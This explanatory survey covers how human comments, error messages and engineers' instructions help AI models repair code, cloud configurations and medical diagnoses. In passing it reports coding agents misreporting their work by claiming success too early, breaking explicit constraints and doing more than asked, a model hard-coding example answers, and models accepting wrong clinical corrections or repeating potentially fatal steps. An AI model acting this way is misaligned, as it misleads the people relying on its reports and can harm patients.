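Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step an agent took and later ran the official tests, which the agent never saw, on each version. GPT-6 Luna needed little correction on SWE-bench Verified. Its first edit was correct in 80% of the runs that reached a correct fix at some point, and it took 1.7 versions on average in those runs. On SWE-bench Pro, the weaker open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B got the first edit right in 38% of such runs and needed an average of 3.6 versions.

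The agents kept working after they had a correct fix. In a typical successful run, 36% of GPT-6 Luna's steps and 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's came after that point, and GPT-6 Luna spent most of that time on further checks. Continuing to work is partly sensible, because an agent can't see the official tests. But in 4% of the runs where GPT-6 Luna had a correct fix, it later broke the fix and submitted faulty code. Among the other agents for which Cim and colleagues report this figure, it ranged from 1% to 8%.

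More checking by the agent is unlikely to catch much of what remains. In the experiments of *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), 78% to 85% of repeated self-checks ended without any change to the code, though some of that code was presumably correct. By contrast, runs with eight differently worded instructions together solved 305 of 500 issues, although choosing the right solution would still require a reliable checker. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) had models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3 repair robot programs, and found that more turns and more reasoning were not associated with more repair.

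By the time a person sees the code, the agent has usually fixed the crashes and missing names that are easy to fix from an error message. The remaining faults tend to be ones that the agent's own tests didn't cover, such as a requirement it misread or an edge case it didn't consider. These faults produce no error message to paste back into the chat, so the person has to find the failure and then give the agent information it lacked, such as a failing test or a sentence about what the program should do.

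## What a human comment adds and how to write one that works

Once the automatic rounds run out, a person's comment may lead to more repairs than one the model could write for itself. Two experiments with real people, from 2023 and 2025, found a large advantage for human comments, but they used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the size of that advantage is out of date. Evidence for 2026 models comes from simulated users and from logs of real sessions. The logs show what developers correct, but not what would have happened without the correction.

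### Programmers and GPT-4 explain the same bugs

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues collected 80 human comments on 40 faulty GPT-4 programs, two programs for each of 20 tasks. All but one of the participants were graduate students. Two participants commented on each program, and GPT-4 wrote two explanations for it. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs based on each comment. The table shows the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

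| Tasks | After GPT-4's explanation | After a person's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| 3 interview level | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| 3 competition level | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Human comments did better on 14 of the 20 tasks, worse on two and equally well on four, so the advantage doesn't come from just a few tasks. But for many programs the comment made little or no difference. Of the 40 programs, nine had no repair that passed, whoever wrote the comment, and another eight had nearly every repair pass after any of the four comments.

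Who wrote the comment also mattered. For three programs, one participant's comment led to 25 successful repairs out of 25, and the other participant's comment led to none.

The human and model comments differed most clearly in accuracy. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, and seven of the 80 human comments. In one task, a candidate needed more votes than any other candidate to win an election, but the faulty program required more than half of all votes. GPT-4 proposed changing this to at least half, which would not fix the error.

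In the study by Olausson and colleagues, 21 of the 73 human comments that seemed correct (29%) suggested a large change, such as a different algorithm, as did 13 of the 48 from GPT-4 (27%). These counts hardly support the paper's claim that people are also better at suggesting large changes. Only two human comments contained pseudocode or Python code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying solutions from the participants.

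The participants saw the error message and both of GPT-4's explanations before writing anything, so the 52.6% measures people improving on a model's diagnosis, which is close to how a developer works today. The experiment covered one correction round.

### Ten rounds with five students

*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested human comments over more rounds, using 300 competitive programming problems published after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo first revised its programs using compiler messages and comments from o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Five computer science graduate students then pointed out the remaining errors in writing for up to ten rounds, but were not allowed to edit the code.

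| Difficulty | First attempt | After automatic feedback | After human comments | Share of remaining failures that people's comments solved | Average comments per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 73% | 92% | 70% | 3.4 |
| Middle | 27% | 33% | 65% | 48% | 5.1 |
| Difficult | 6% | 8% | 29% | 23% | 6.9 |
| All | 33% | 38% | 62% | 39% | – |

Automatic feedback added five percentage points and the students added another 24. Harder problems took many more comments per success. If the averages in the last column cover the problems still failing when the students began, the students wrote about five comments for each additional easy problem solved, 11 for each middle one and 30 for each difficult one.

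As in the 2023 experiment, people were much better than the automatic process at finding errors. The automatic process found 40% of the errors, and 23% of its reports were correct. The students found 71%, and 81% of their reports were correct. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 87% of the errors that a student had described accurately, so it had more trouble finding errors than using comments to fix them.

The students' comments worked better on some kinds of error than on others. Calculation errors fell from 25 after automatic feedback to four after human comments, and errors from incomplete code fell from 99 to 55. "Suboptimal" errors barely changed, from 20 to 19. Yang and colleagues suggest that a person may have to edit the code to fix these errors, as well as faults in the program's control flow (the order in which it runs its steps).

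The experiment did not compare human comments with blind retries, so some of the 24 points may be due to the extra attempts. The dataset also includes correct solutions and notes on the right algorithm, which Yang and colleagues prepared partly to help people comment and which a developer working on a new problem would not have.

### What simulated novices and experts can show

Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate a novice and an expert, and tested the comments from each on 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten correction rounds. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end. Every kind of feedback included compiler messages.

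| Feedback | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 50.8% | 45.4% | 31.4% |
| Novice comments, no tests | 50.8% | 45.4% | 31.7% |
| Full test results, no comments | 67.6% | 64.8% | 40.0% |
| Full test results and novice comments | 69.6% | 70.8% | 51.8% |
| Expert comments, no tests | 82.3% | 86.7% | 80.9% |
| Full test results and expert comments | 86.2% | 91.8% | 83.7% |

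Novice comments without tests added almost nothing, because the simulated novice mostly put compiler or test output into words. The programs nearly always compiled, so without test results it usually had nothing to report. A real novice could run the program and notice that a total looks far too high.

When test results were available, novice comments added 12 points for the smallest model and 2 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger models can work out a repair from the raw test results, while weaker ones need an explanation of them.

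The simulated expert had the correct solution, so the expert rows show how well a model can follow an accurate comment. Han and colleagues checked whether the expert gave the solution away and found that only 2.5% of its comments mentioned the reference code and 0.1% included corrected code. One round of expert comments raised GPT-4's success rate from 46.0% to 70.0%, while showing it the correct code raised the rate to 97.9%. So the comments were not copies of the solution, though a comment can reveal the right approach without quoting any code.

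A simulation like this can compare kinds of feedback under identical conditions, which is nearly impossible with real people, but it can't show how often a real reviewer would find the fault. The students in Yang and colleagues' experiment, who didn't start with a comparison between the faulty program and the correct one, missed 29% of the errors.

The results also depend heavily on how the simulated person is built. Yang and colleagues had o1-mini play a teacher with access to the reference material. On problems GPT-4 Turbo had not seen in training, the teacher's comments raised its success rate from 32.8% to 43.1%. With real students, the success rate started at about the same level and reached 62%. The procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but here the simulated teacher seems to have helped less than real people did.

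The bias may be in the opposite direction in Han and colleagues' study. Two raters compared the simulated expert's comments with real users' comments from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. They found 55% of the simulated comments and 35% of the real ones helpful. They thought 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones read like a human expert's.

Predicting what a particular person wants is harder still. *TellOnce* (2026) checked a simulated user against five real researchers on 790 judgments about whether an agent's behaviour needed correction. The simulated user recognised 95% of the cases in which the researcher would have corrected the agent, but its comments expressed the researcher's preference in only 67% of them.

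Newer simulations therefore start from recordings of real sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays such sessions with different agents and reports how much correction each agent needed and whether its final code was right. Two agents that write equally good code may take up very different amounts of a person's time. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds the simulated user from a developer's own sessions. Sixteen users of coding agents had their own work replayed with three agents whose names were hidden. After comparing the replays, 12 of them learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough.

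### What developers correct in 2026

In the experiments, a comment explained why a program failed its tests, but developers working with coding agents more often have to explain what they wanted.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so developers often discover a misunderstanding only after the agent has acted on it.

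Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what such objections were about. Their 20,574 sessions run to April 2026 and include some from an earlier release of Baumann and colleagues' data. GPT-5.4 found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and sorted them into categories that can overlap:

| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
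|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10% |

Objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The shares about broken constraints and about misreported work grew, while the share about faulty code shrank. This is consistent with agents fixing more of their own bugs before anyone sees the code.

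In 44% of misreadings, the developer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a reasonable guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. A comment can fix this by adding the missing fact. When an agent broke a constraint, however, it usually already had the information.

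Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the visible resolutions came after the developer explicitly objected, but this is weak evidence that objecting works. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, partly because people seldom tell an agent that a fix worked. The study also counted only episodes in which the developer objected, so it leaves out mistakes that agents corrected before anyone complained.

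### Why another example may not be enough

A developer who can't easily explain a rule may prefer to give the model another example. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could work out 172 functions from examples alone, given as pairs of inputs and outputs. No people took part. When a model's program matched all the examples so far but was still wrong, a script compared it with the correct code and supplied new examples on which the two differed.

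These counterexamples added little. For most of the five small open-weight models, over 95% of the eventual successes came in the first round, before any counterexample. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 82% to 90%, depending on how many examples it received at a time. This is partly because the test ended an attempt as soon as a program contradicted any example the model had been given, whereas in everyday use the model could have tried again.

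Another problem with examples is that a model can hard-code the answers. When the intended function was to add 17 to a number, Llama 2, a 2023 model, wrote a program that returned the right answer for each of the three numbers in the examples and zero for every other number. A model can respond to a counterexample in the same way, by adding a special case and leaving the faulty rule unchanged.

A few words of description helped much more. When the examples included a keyword for the type of task, such as "arithmetic operation", GPT-4o-mini's success rate within five attempts rose from 26% to 45%. With a full description, it reached 88%. An example is therefore most useful alongside a sentence that states the rule.

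### Rewriting a vague comment

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that returns a shop's revenue for each month after refunds. The agent's tests pass, but the totals don't match the shop's accounts. A hurried comment might be:

> The monthly totals are still wrong. Please check the refunds.

The model now has to guess what is wrong with the refunds, and it may change code that was correct. This comment is more useful:

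> `monthly_revenue` subtracts each refund in the month we paid it, but our accounts subtract it in the month of the original order. For example, if two March orders are for 100 and 40, and we refund the 40 in April, the function returns 140 for March and −40 for April. It should return 100 and 0. Don't change the currency conversion, and add this example to the tests.

The comment shows where the fault is, adds a fact the agent could not have found in the code, and gives an example for checking the repair. Its last sentence protects a part that already works and makes the example available to every later automatic round.

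A comment that accurately describes the fault is often enough, even if it doesn't suggest a fix. Yang and colleagues asked their students to identify errors, and GPT-4 Turbo fixed most of the errors they described correctly. A commenter who also suggests a fix can get the fix wrong. One participant in Olausson and colleagues' study correctly noticed that a program for dividing cards between two players began with a division that the rules forbade. The participant then suggested starting the search for the smallest difference at negative infinity, which would have made the program return negative infinity every time.

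A fix is more useful when the program needs a different method. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models summarised the requirements of difficult problems with 90% accuracy but chose the right algorithm only 41% of the time, so naming a better algorithm probably gives the model information it lacks.

If the model could not have known a rule, as with the refunds, the comment has to state it. If the rule was already in the request and the code doesn't follow it, a counterexample shows where the code fails. When both are easy to write, including both is worthwhile because the agent can use the example to check whether it has understood the rule.

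None of these studies directly compared reporting one fault at a time with reporting several at once. The closest evidence is Han and colleagues' finding that extra information can distract weaker models. Adding full test results to expert comments raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 86.7% to 91.8%, but lowered that of Qwen1.5 32B, an older model, from 75.9% to 57.1%. With a capable model, it makes sense to list all the unrelated faults at once, each with its own example, because every extra round means another review. If one fault may be causing the others, it's better to report that one first and see what remains.

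It also makes sense to separate observations from guesses. "April shows −40" is an observation, while "the date filter is probably wrong" is a guess that an agent can test before changing anything. In the 2023 experiment, seven of the 80 human comments expressed doubt and none of GPT-4's did, but Olausson and colleagues didn't test whether expressing doubt led to better repairs.

When an agent breaks a constraint, such as by changing four files after being told to change only one, a script that rejects changes to any other file is more reliable than repeating the instruction. Repetition gives the agent no new information, and Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept ignoring some instructions after several reminders. The script also carries over to later sessions, where the same kinds of trouble tend to return. After a session in which the developer objected, the next session on the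 same project also contained an objection 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one.

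## Configurations: escalating from error messages to an engineer

A configuration file describes how a server, network or cloud account should be set up. Before anyone relies on it, one program can check its format, another can check that its settings exist, and a trial deployment can show whether the cloud provider accepts them. An engineer needs to step in only when the results of these checks no longer help the model correct the file.

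Feedback can escalate in three steps. Suppose a model writes a file for a private cloud network and leaves out the network's address range. A general notice reports only that the file failed a check. The full error message adds the provider's report of the missing value. An engineer's instruction gives the correction, such as "add the address range 10.0.0.0/16 to the network".

### Twenty automatic prompts and two human ones

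In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate a Cisco router's configuration into the format of Juniper, another manufacturer. One program, Batfish, found invalid Juniper syntax, and another, Campion, found differences in behaviour between the original and the translation. A script turned each finding into a prompt in plain English, and a person wrote a more specific prompt when GPT-4 got stuck.

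The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and two human ones before neither program found an error. Mondal and colleagues define leverage as the ratio of automatic to human prompts, which was 10 here. In a second task, GPT-4 configured a network of seven routers so that internet providers could not reach each other through it. That took 12 automatic prompts and two human ones, a leverage of 6.

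Of the eight kinds of translation error that the study lists, GPT-4 fixed six from automatic prompts, including a missing setting and a wrong link cost. The other two involved rules that Cisco and Juniper express differently. In one case, the translated configuration passed on some routes that the original held back. GPT-4 usually changed nothing when the automatic prompt described this difference, but it fixed the problem when a person told it to add a "from bgp" condition to the routing policies. (BGP is the protocol that networks use to exchange routes.)

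The seven-router task produced a similar failure. GPT-4 wrote a filter that blocked a route only if it carried all four specified tags, although any one of them should have been enough. A counterexample from Batfish didn't help. A person had to tell GPT-4 to put each tag in a separate rule.

GPT-4 also sometimes introduced a syntax error while repairing the router's behaviour, and sometimes reintroduced an error it had already fixed. Some of the 20 automatic prompts dealt with the new syntax errors, so these mistakes increased the leverage without saving anyone any work.

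Higher leverage therefore does not always mean less human work. A model that made more syntax errors might need 40 automatic prompts and the same two human prompts, which would double the leverage to 20. A better model might need two automatic prompts and one human prompt, which would reduce the leverage to 2 but halve the number of prompts the person writes. Mondal and colleagues noted in 2023 that leverage would fall if a future model, "say GPT-6", produced near-perfect configurations.

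The measure also counts every automatic prompt as one that a person would otherwise have written, and it ignores how long each prompt takes. Working out that the policies lacked a "from bgp" condition takes someone who knows both formats. The two leverage figures come from one task each, and a third human prompt would have lowered the leverage of 10 to less than 7. Minutes of human work per accepted configuration would be more useful to someone running such a loop.

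### Six models and 153 cloud templates

Zhang and colleagues built all three kinds of feedback into a system called IaCGen and tested it in 2025 on 153 tasks. Each task was to write a CloudFormation template, a file that Amazon's cloud service AWS uses to set up servers, storage and networks. A template had to pass a format check, then a check of its settings, then a real deployment in an empty test account. At each check, the model received up to two general notices and then up to four full error messages. The table shows the share of templates that deployed successfully with this automatic feedback.

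| Model | First attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 53.6% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 51.6% | 70.7% | 74.8% |

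Correction kept helping for more rounds here than for short Python programs. On average, the first four rounds fixed 36% of the failing templates, the next five fixed 39% of those that remained, and the five after that fixed 14%. One likely reason is that a template had to pass three checks in turn, and the first two prompts at each check contained almost no information.

General notices led to success on 4.6% to 17.6% of templates, depending on the model, and full error messages on 28.1% to 51.0%. Models got twice as many attempts with the full messages, but on templates that the general notices had failed to fix. Since a full message is no harder to send, a practical loop can skip the general notice.

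Keeping the conversation history also helped. Claude 3.5 needed an average of 4.55 attempts when given the whole exchange and 5.41 when given only the original request, the latest template and its error. Without the history, it often reintroduced errors it had already corrected, as GPT-4 had done with the router.

Zhang and colleagues then added an engineer, who could give up to four instructions at each check. Within 25 attempts, every model deployed more than 90% of its templates, and both Claude models reached 98%. The gains from this stage ranged from 2.6 to 37.9 percentage points. Claude 3.5 had little room to improve because it had already deployed 95.5% of its templates.

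### How much of the gain came from the engineer

The human stage gave the models more attempts as well as better feedback, and no comparison run received the same number of extra error messages instead. The average rose by only four points between the tenth and fifteenth attempts, which suggests that more error messages would have helped little. But a template left the automatic loop after six corrections at the same check, so this limit may explain some of the flattening.

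A longer run on a related task gives some idea of how much extra attempts help. In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software*, Melone, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write recipes that tell the package manager Spack how to install scientific software. With automatic feedback alone, 74% of the packages installed within five repair attempts and about 83% within 15, after which the success rate stayed flat up to the thirtieth. Extra attempts could plausibly explain a gain of a few points in IaCGen, but probably not a gain of 38 points.

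A bigger problem is that the engineer wrote the instructions with the reference templates at hand, along with the error messages and web searches. An instruction to add the range 10.0.0.0/16 may repeat the reference template. The results above 90% are good evidence that models can carry out exact instructions. An engineer who first had to work out the solution would probably do less well.

Some of the engineer's work was also avoidable. The most common error, at 14.7% of the total, was a blank value in the template, such as the name of a login key. The models seem to have written the template for a user who already had a key and would fill in its name. That is often reasonable in everyday use, but the test account was empty and there was no user to fill in the value. o3-mini also tended to put extra spaces inside brackets. This error often persisted until the engineer explained the correct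 format, though an automatic formatter could have removed the spaces.

### Templates that deploy but miss the request

A template can deploy successfully without giving the user what they asked for. For 51 of the 153 tasks, a cloud expert listed the resources and settings that the template needed. Averaged over the six models, 58.8% of templates contained all the required resources and 40.5% contained all the required settings, but only 25.2% contained both.

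Zhang and colleagues also ran the deployable templates through Checkov, a program that scans configurations for security problems. The templates passed 75.3% of the checks, but a single failure is enough to leave a system exposed. Of the templates for which Checkov had relevant checks, only 8.4% passed all of them.

These low figures are not surprising, because a correction loop improves what its checker measures and the models had received no feedback on either point. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) pointed out in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* that even an empty file would pass a check of CloudFormation's rules. Melone and colleagues collected a less extreme example, a generated recipe for the geometry library CGAL that installed correctly but contained little more than a version number and a download address. The maintainers' recipe has 182 lines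 of constraints, dependencies and options.

The model may also lack facts that a syntax check can't supply. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) describes an agent whose output had valid syntax only a third of the time. Automatic correction fixed 87.5% of the syntax errors within five rounds, yet none of the resulting configurations was correct. Accuracy rose to 46% when the agent could retrieve the relevant parts of the network's current configuration, and to 77% when it first described them in plain language. These percentages fit six and ten correct answers out of 13, so the test was probably small, but information about the network was clearly more useful than another syntax check.

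Tests that check for the intended result would help, but someone has to write them. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 realistic changes to existing cloud projects, each with an instruction and tests. Most of the open-source projects it drew on had no thorough tests, and an engineer could finish only about five tasks a day, even with a model drafting the material. The best of the 20 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, completed 34% of the changes in one attempt.

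### What a third retry adds

Later studies mostly let a model correct configurations for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, and suggest that two retries are usually enough. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave three models 50 Terraform files, each with a known security problem. A repair counted only if a security scanner no longer found the problem and found no new ones. With one attempt, the models fixed 32% to 50% of the files, depending on the model and the wording of the request. With up to two retries and the scanner's findings as feedback, they fixed 68% to 92%.

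Claude Opus 4.6 did best, fixing 17 files on the first attempt, 28 on the second and one on the third. Chauhan says a "third retry" adds two percentage points on average, but this was the third attempt, so the second retry. Some of the gain on the second attempt may have made up for a poor first request, which required the answer in a rigid data format. With a plainer request, 23 of the files were fixed in one attempt.

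Scanner feedback helped when a repair looked sensible but didn't fix the problem. In one file, a server's disk was unencrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first turned off the server's public address, which may be good practice but left the disk unencrypted. It encrypted the disk after receiving the scanner's result. On three other files, however, Sonnet failed with feedback but had succeeded with a single plain request, so here too a fresh start is worth trying before calling an engineer. Simpler files may need no correction. Both Claude models fixed all 20 files for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, on the first attempt.

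In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) allowed three retries on 186 Terraform tasks, and the third added very little. GPT-4o rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, but it had already solved 83% by the second attempt, so the last two retries together added about one point. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 45.7% to 62.9% and gained more from the later attempts. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) reports that rules telling a network monitor which traffic to flag were either valid at once or took considerable effort to fix, in some cases four corrections. With DeepSeek-R1 70B, rules that needed correction took 1.78 rounds on average. Rules were abandoned after five failures, so this average excludes any further rounds they would have needed.

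More retries can also break settings that were already secure. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote a Terraform file and had up to five rounds to repair it. In 13.8% of the runs, a new version failed a security check that the previous version had passed. Under a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%.

The two counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If a file has two storage areas and only one is encrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails. The broader count can include that as a regression even when nothing has got worse. The stricter count requires the check to pass everywhere before the repair and fail everywhere after it, so it misses a repair that removes encryption from one of two encrypted areas. The true rate is probably between the two.

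Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds. The average share of checks passed was 83.1% after the third round, 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. But files left the loop once they passed everything, so the later averages cover fewer and probably harder files, and the small drop after the fifth round is weak evidence of harm. The size of the edits may be a better warning sign. Rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. It therefore makes sense to ask for the smallest change that fixes the error and to rerun every earlier check, although the study didn't test this advice.

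### Missing names, hidden rules and faulty checkers

Fixing the failures that remain after a few rounds often requires a specific piece of information. In Jouini's study, 27 of the 69 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still failed (39%) involved properties that don't exist in Terraform. The error message identifies the invented name as invalid but doesn't give the right one, so the model can only guess again. GPT-4o had this problem in two of its 29 remaining failures, presumably because it had learned more of the correct names.

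An engineer could look up the name, but the model can often do so itself. Letting the Qwen model search the documentation while writing raised its success rate from 14.0% to 45.7% before any correction. Clearer error messages also help. When Melone and colleagues added a program that lists missing fields and undefined dependencies, GPT-4.1's success rate within five repair attempts rose from 38.9% to 60%. An engineer's time is better spent supplying facts that the model can't get from the documentation or a checker.

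Some of those facts belong in the original request. After correction, 14 of GPT-4o's configurations were valid but failed Jouini's final check, which compared each one with a written policy. Eleven of them passed once GPT-4o could read the policy. In these cases the policy required labels, such as "example" for a storage area, that the request had not mentioned. Some of the mismatches with user intent in IaCGen may have a similar cause, since the expert's list could include settings that the request left open.

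The checker caused the other three failures. Two policies contradicted themselves, and the query for a third searched the wrong place. Chauhan found a comparable problem in two files. The scanner applied its rule to the whole file, so a correct repair still failed if another part of the file broke the same rule. Chauhan reports that Claude Opus 4.6 would score 98% without these two files, though 46 fixes out of 48 is 96%. When the checker is wrong, further comments to the model are wasted and may lead it to change something that was right.

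Hidden requirements will probably cause a larger share of failures as models improve. With no retrieval or correction, the policy check accounted for 18 of GPT-4o's 109 failures and 28 of the newer GPT-5.4's 70. Before an engineer writes a third or fourth instruction about the same failure, it's worth reading the rule the configuration broke and checking whether the model had access to it.

### When the model should ask a question

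Sometimes a request has two reasonable meanings that both lead to a valid configuration, so no error message can show which one the user wants. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, studied this problem in the ordered lists of rules that routers use to accept or reject routes and traffic. The router applies the first rule that matches.

Suppose a user asks for a rule that accepts routes to a certain block of addresses if they carry a certain tag, and the model writes it correctly. The existing list already rejects every route that has passed through a particular network, and some routes match both rules. The router accepts these routes if the new rule goes at the top of the list and rejects them if it goes at the bottom. The user may not know that the older rule exists, so they are unlikely to have specified which rule should take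 priority.

Mondal and colleagues built a prototype called Clarify that looks for a route on which the two placements differ. It shows the user the route and both outcomes, and asks which outcome is right. This is easier to answer than where the rule should go, because the user only has to know what should happen to the route.

When a new rule overlaps with many old ones, their method starts with the overlapping rule in the middle of the list. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions. With 31 overlapping rules there are 32 possible positions, so five answers are enough to find the right one.

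Such overlaps are common. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 traffic filters and 140 of 800 routing policies contained overlapping rules. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 traffic filters contained overlapping rules with opposite effects. Many of these were simple exceptions to a general rule, and without them the share was 18.6%.

In a small test with three routers, the user answered 5, 6 and 6 questions. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time, so there were no automatic corrections and the leverage would be zero, even though the user's answers settled something that no number of error messages could have. Mondal and colleagues call the work a toy demonstration. The prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list, and the user still has to check a short formal description of each new rule.

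The same approach could have prevented some of the failures in IaCGen. When a template needs a login key that the request doesn't mention, the model could ask, "Do you already have a key, or should the template create one?" The user could answer in a few seconds, before the first deployment.

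## Diagnoses: correcting an answer that no test can check

No program can reject a wrong diagnosis the way a cloud provider rejects a faulty template within minutes. A biopsy may eventually show what a patient has, and a second outage may show that engineers blamed the wrong component for the first. Until then, the only check is a person's opinion, which may be wrong.

Bad advice does more harm in diagnosis than in a programming loop, where a program that has passed its tests gets no further comments. Nobody knows which diagnoses are already right, so people "correct" some of those too, and if the model accepts these changes, the number of right answers falls. Bian Que's engineers avoided this problem because they had a reference diagnosis for every event.

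### What a clinician's list does to the model's list

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how good and bad input affected AI models' answers on 61 hospital cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions: with the case description alone, with an expert's input added, and with misleading input added. Each answer contained a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses, along with next steps such as tests.

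The expert input listed diagnoses from the journal's discussion of the case, including the correct one, and the steps that had led to it. For the misleading input, Lopez and colleagues deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. In both conditions, they instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

With expert input, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. With misleading input, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 variants. Four variants without extended reasoning account for about 60% of the total loss: GPT-4o (29.8 points), Llama 3.3 70B (17.2), Qwen3-80B Instruct (11.7) and GPT-5 with reasoning turned off (10.4). The other 17 lost about 2.6 points on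 average, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting did not decline.

Part of the 20.4-point gain is repetition. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list would have scored 100% without understanding the case. The share of model lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% without input to 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis also moved into first place more often in all 21 variants, which may reflect some real reasoning. But, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, no one can cleanly separate reasoning from repetition when the input contains the answer.

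The gain looks even smaller if a doctor reads both lists. When the clinician's list already contains the right diagnosis, the model adds little by repeating it. The model's list is most useful when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases seeing the clinician's list made the model's list worse.

Lopez and colleagues also used input that 28 clinicians had written for six cases in an earlier trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. In 25 of the 92 submissions, the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis and the proposed next steps left out actions needed to reach it.

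### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues then continued the conversations in which the model's list contained the right diagnosis, and asked the model to commit to one. A scripted clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

The table shows how often the model changed its answer. The last two columns apply these rates to an invented set of 100 disagreements in which either the model or the clinician is right.

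| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction | Right answers at the end if the clinician is right in 20 | Right answers at the end if the clinician is right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 22 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 20 | 80 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 39 | 80 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 61 | 80 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 80 | 40 |
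| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 77 | 28 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every correction, so they ended up about as accurate as the clinician. If the clinician is right in only 20 of 100 disagreements, GPT-4o goes from 80 right answers to 22, while GPT-5 with reasoning stays at 80. But if the clinician is right in 80, GPT-5 with reasoning improves only from 20 to 40, because it also rejects valid corrections.

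GPT-5 without reasoning was the best of these at telling good corrections from bad ones, but still accepted nearly half of the bad ones. For models that rarely change their answer, Lopez and colleagues recommend treating the answer as a separate second opinion rather than trying to persuade the model to change it.

Giving reasons for a wrong correction also affected how often models accepted it, but the direction of the effect varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 16.5% of wrong corrections when no reasons were given and 45.7% when they were. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 73.9% without reasons to 42.9% with them. A bare assertion may have worked as a sign of authority for that model, but the experiment can't confirm this. Nearly all variants accepted implausible diagnoses less often than plausible ones, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of diagnoses that an experienced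 clinician would not have considered.

### Dangerous next steps and three remedies

The misleading input also contained 246 next steps that clinicians had rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. These percentages are consistent with 21 and three steps out of 27, so the estimates for this group are rough.

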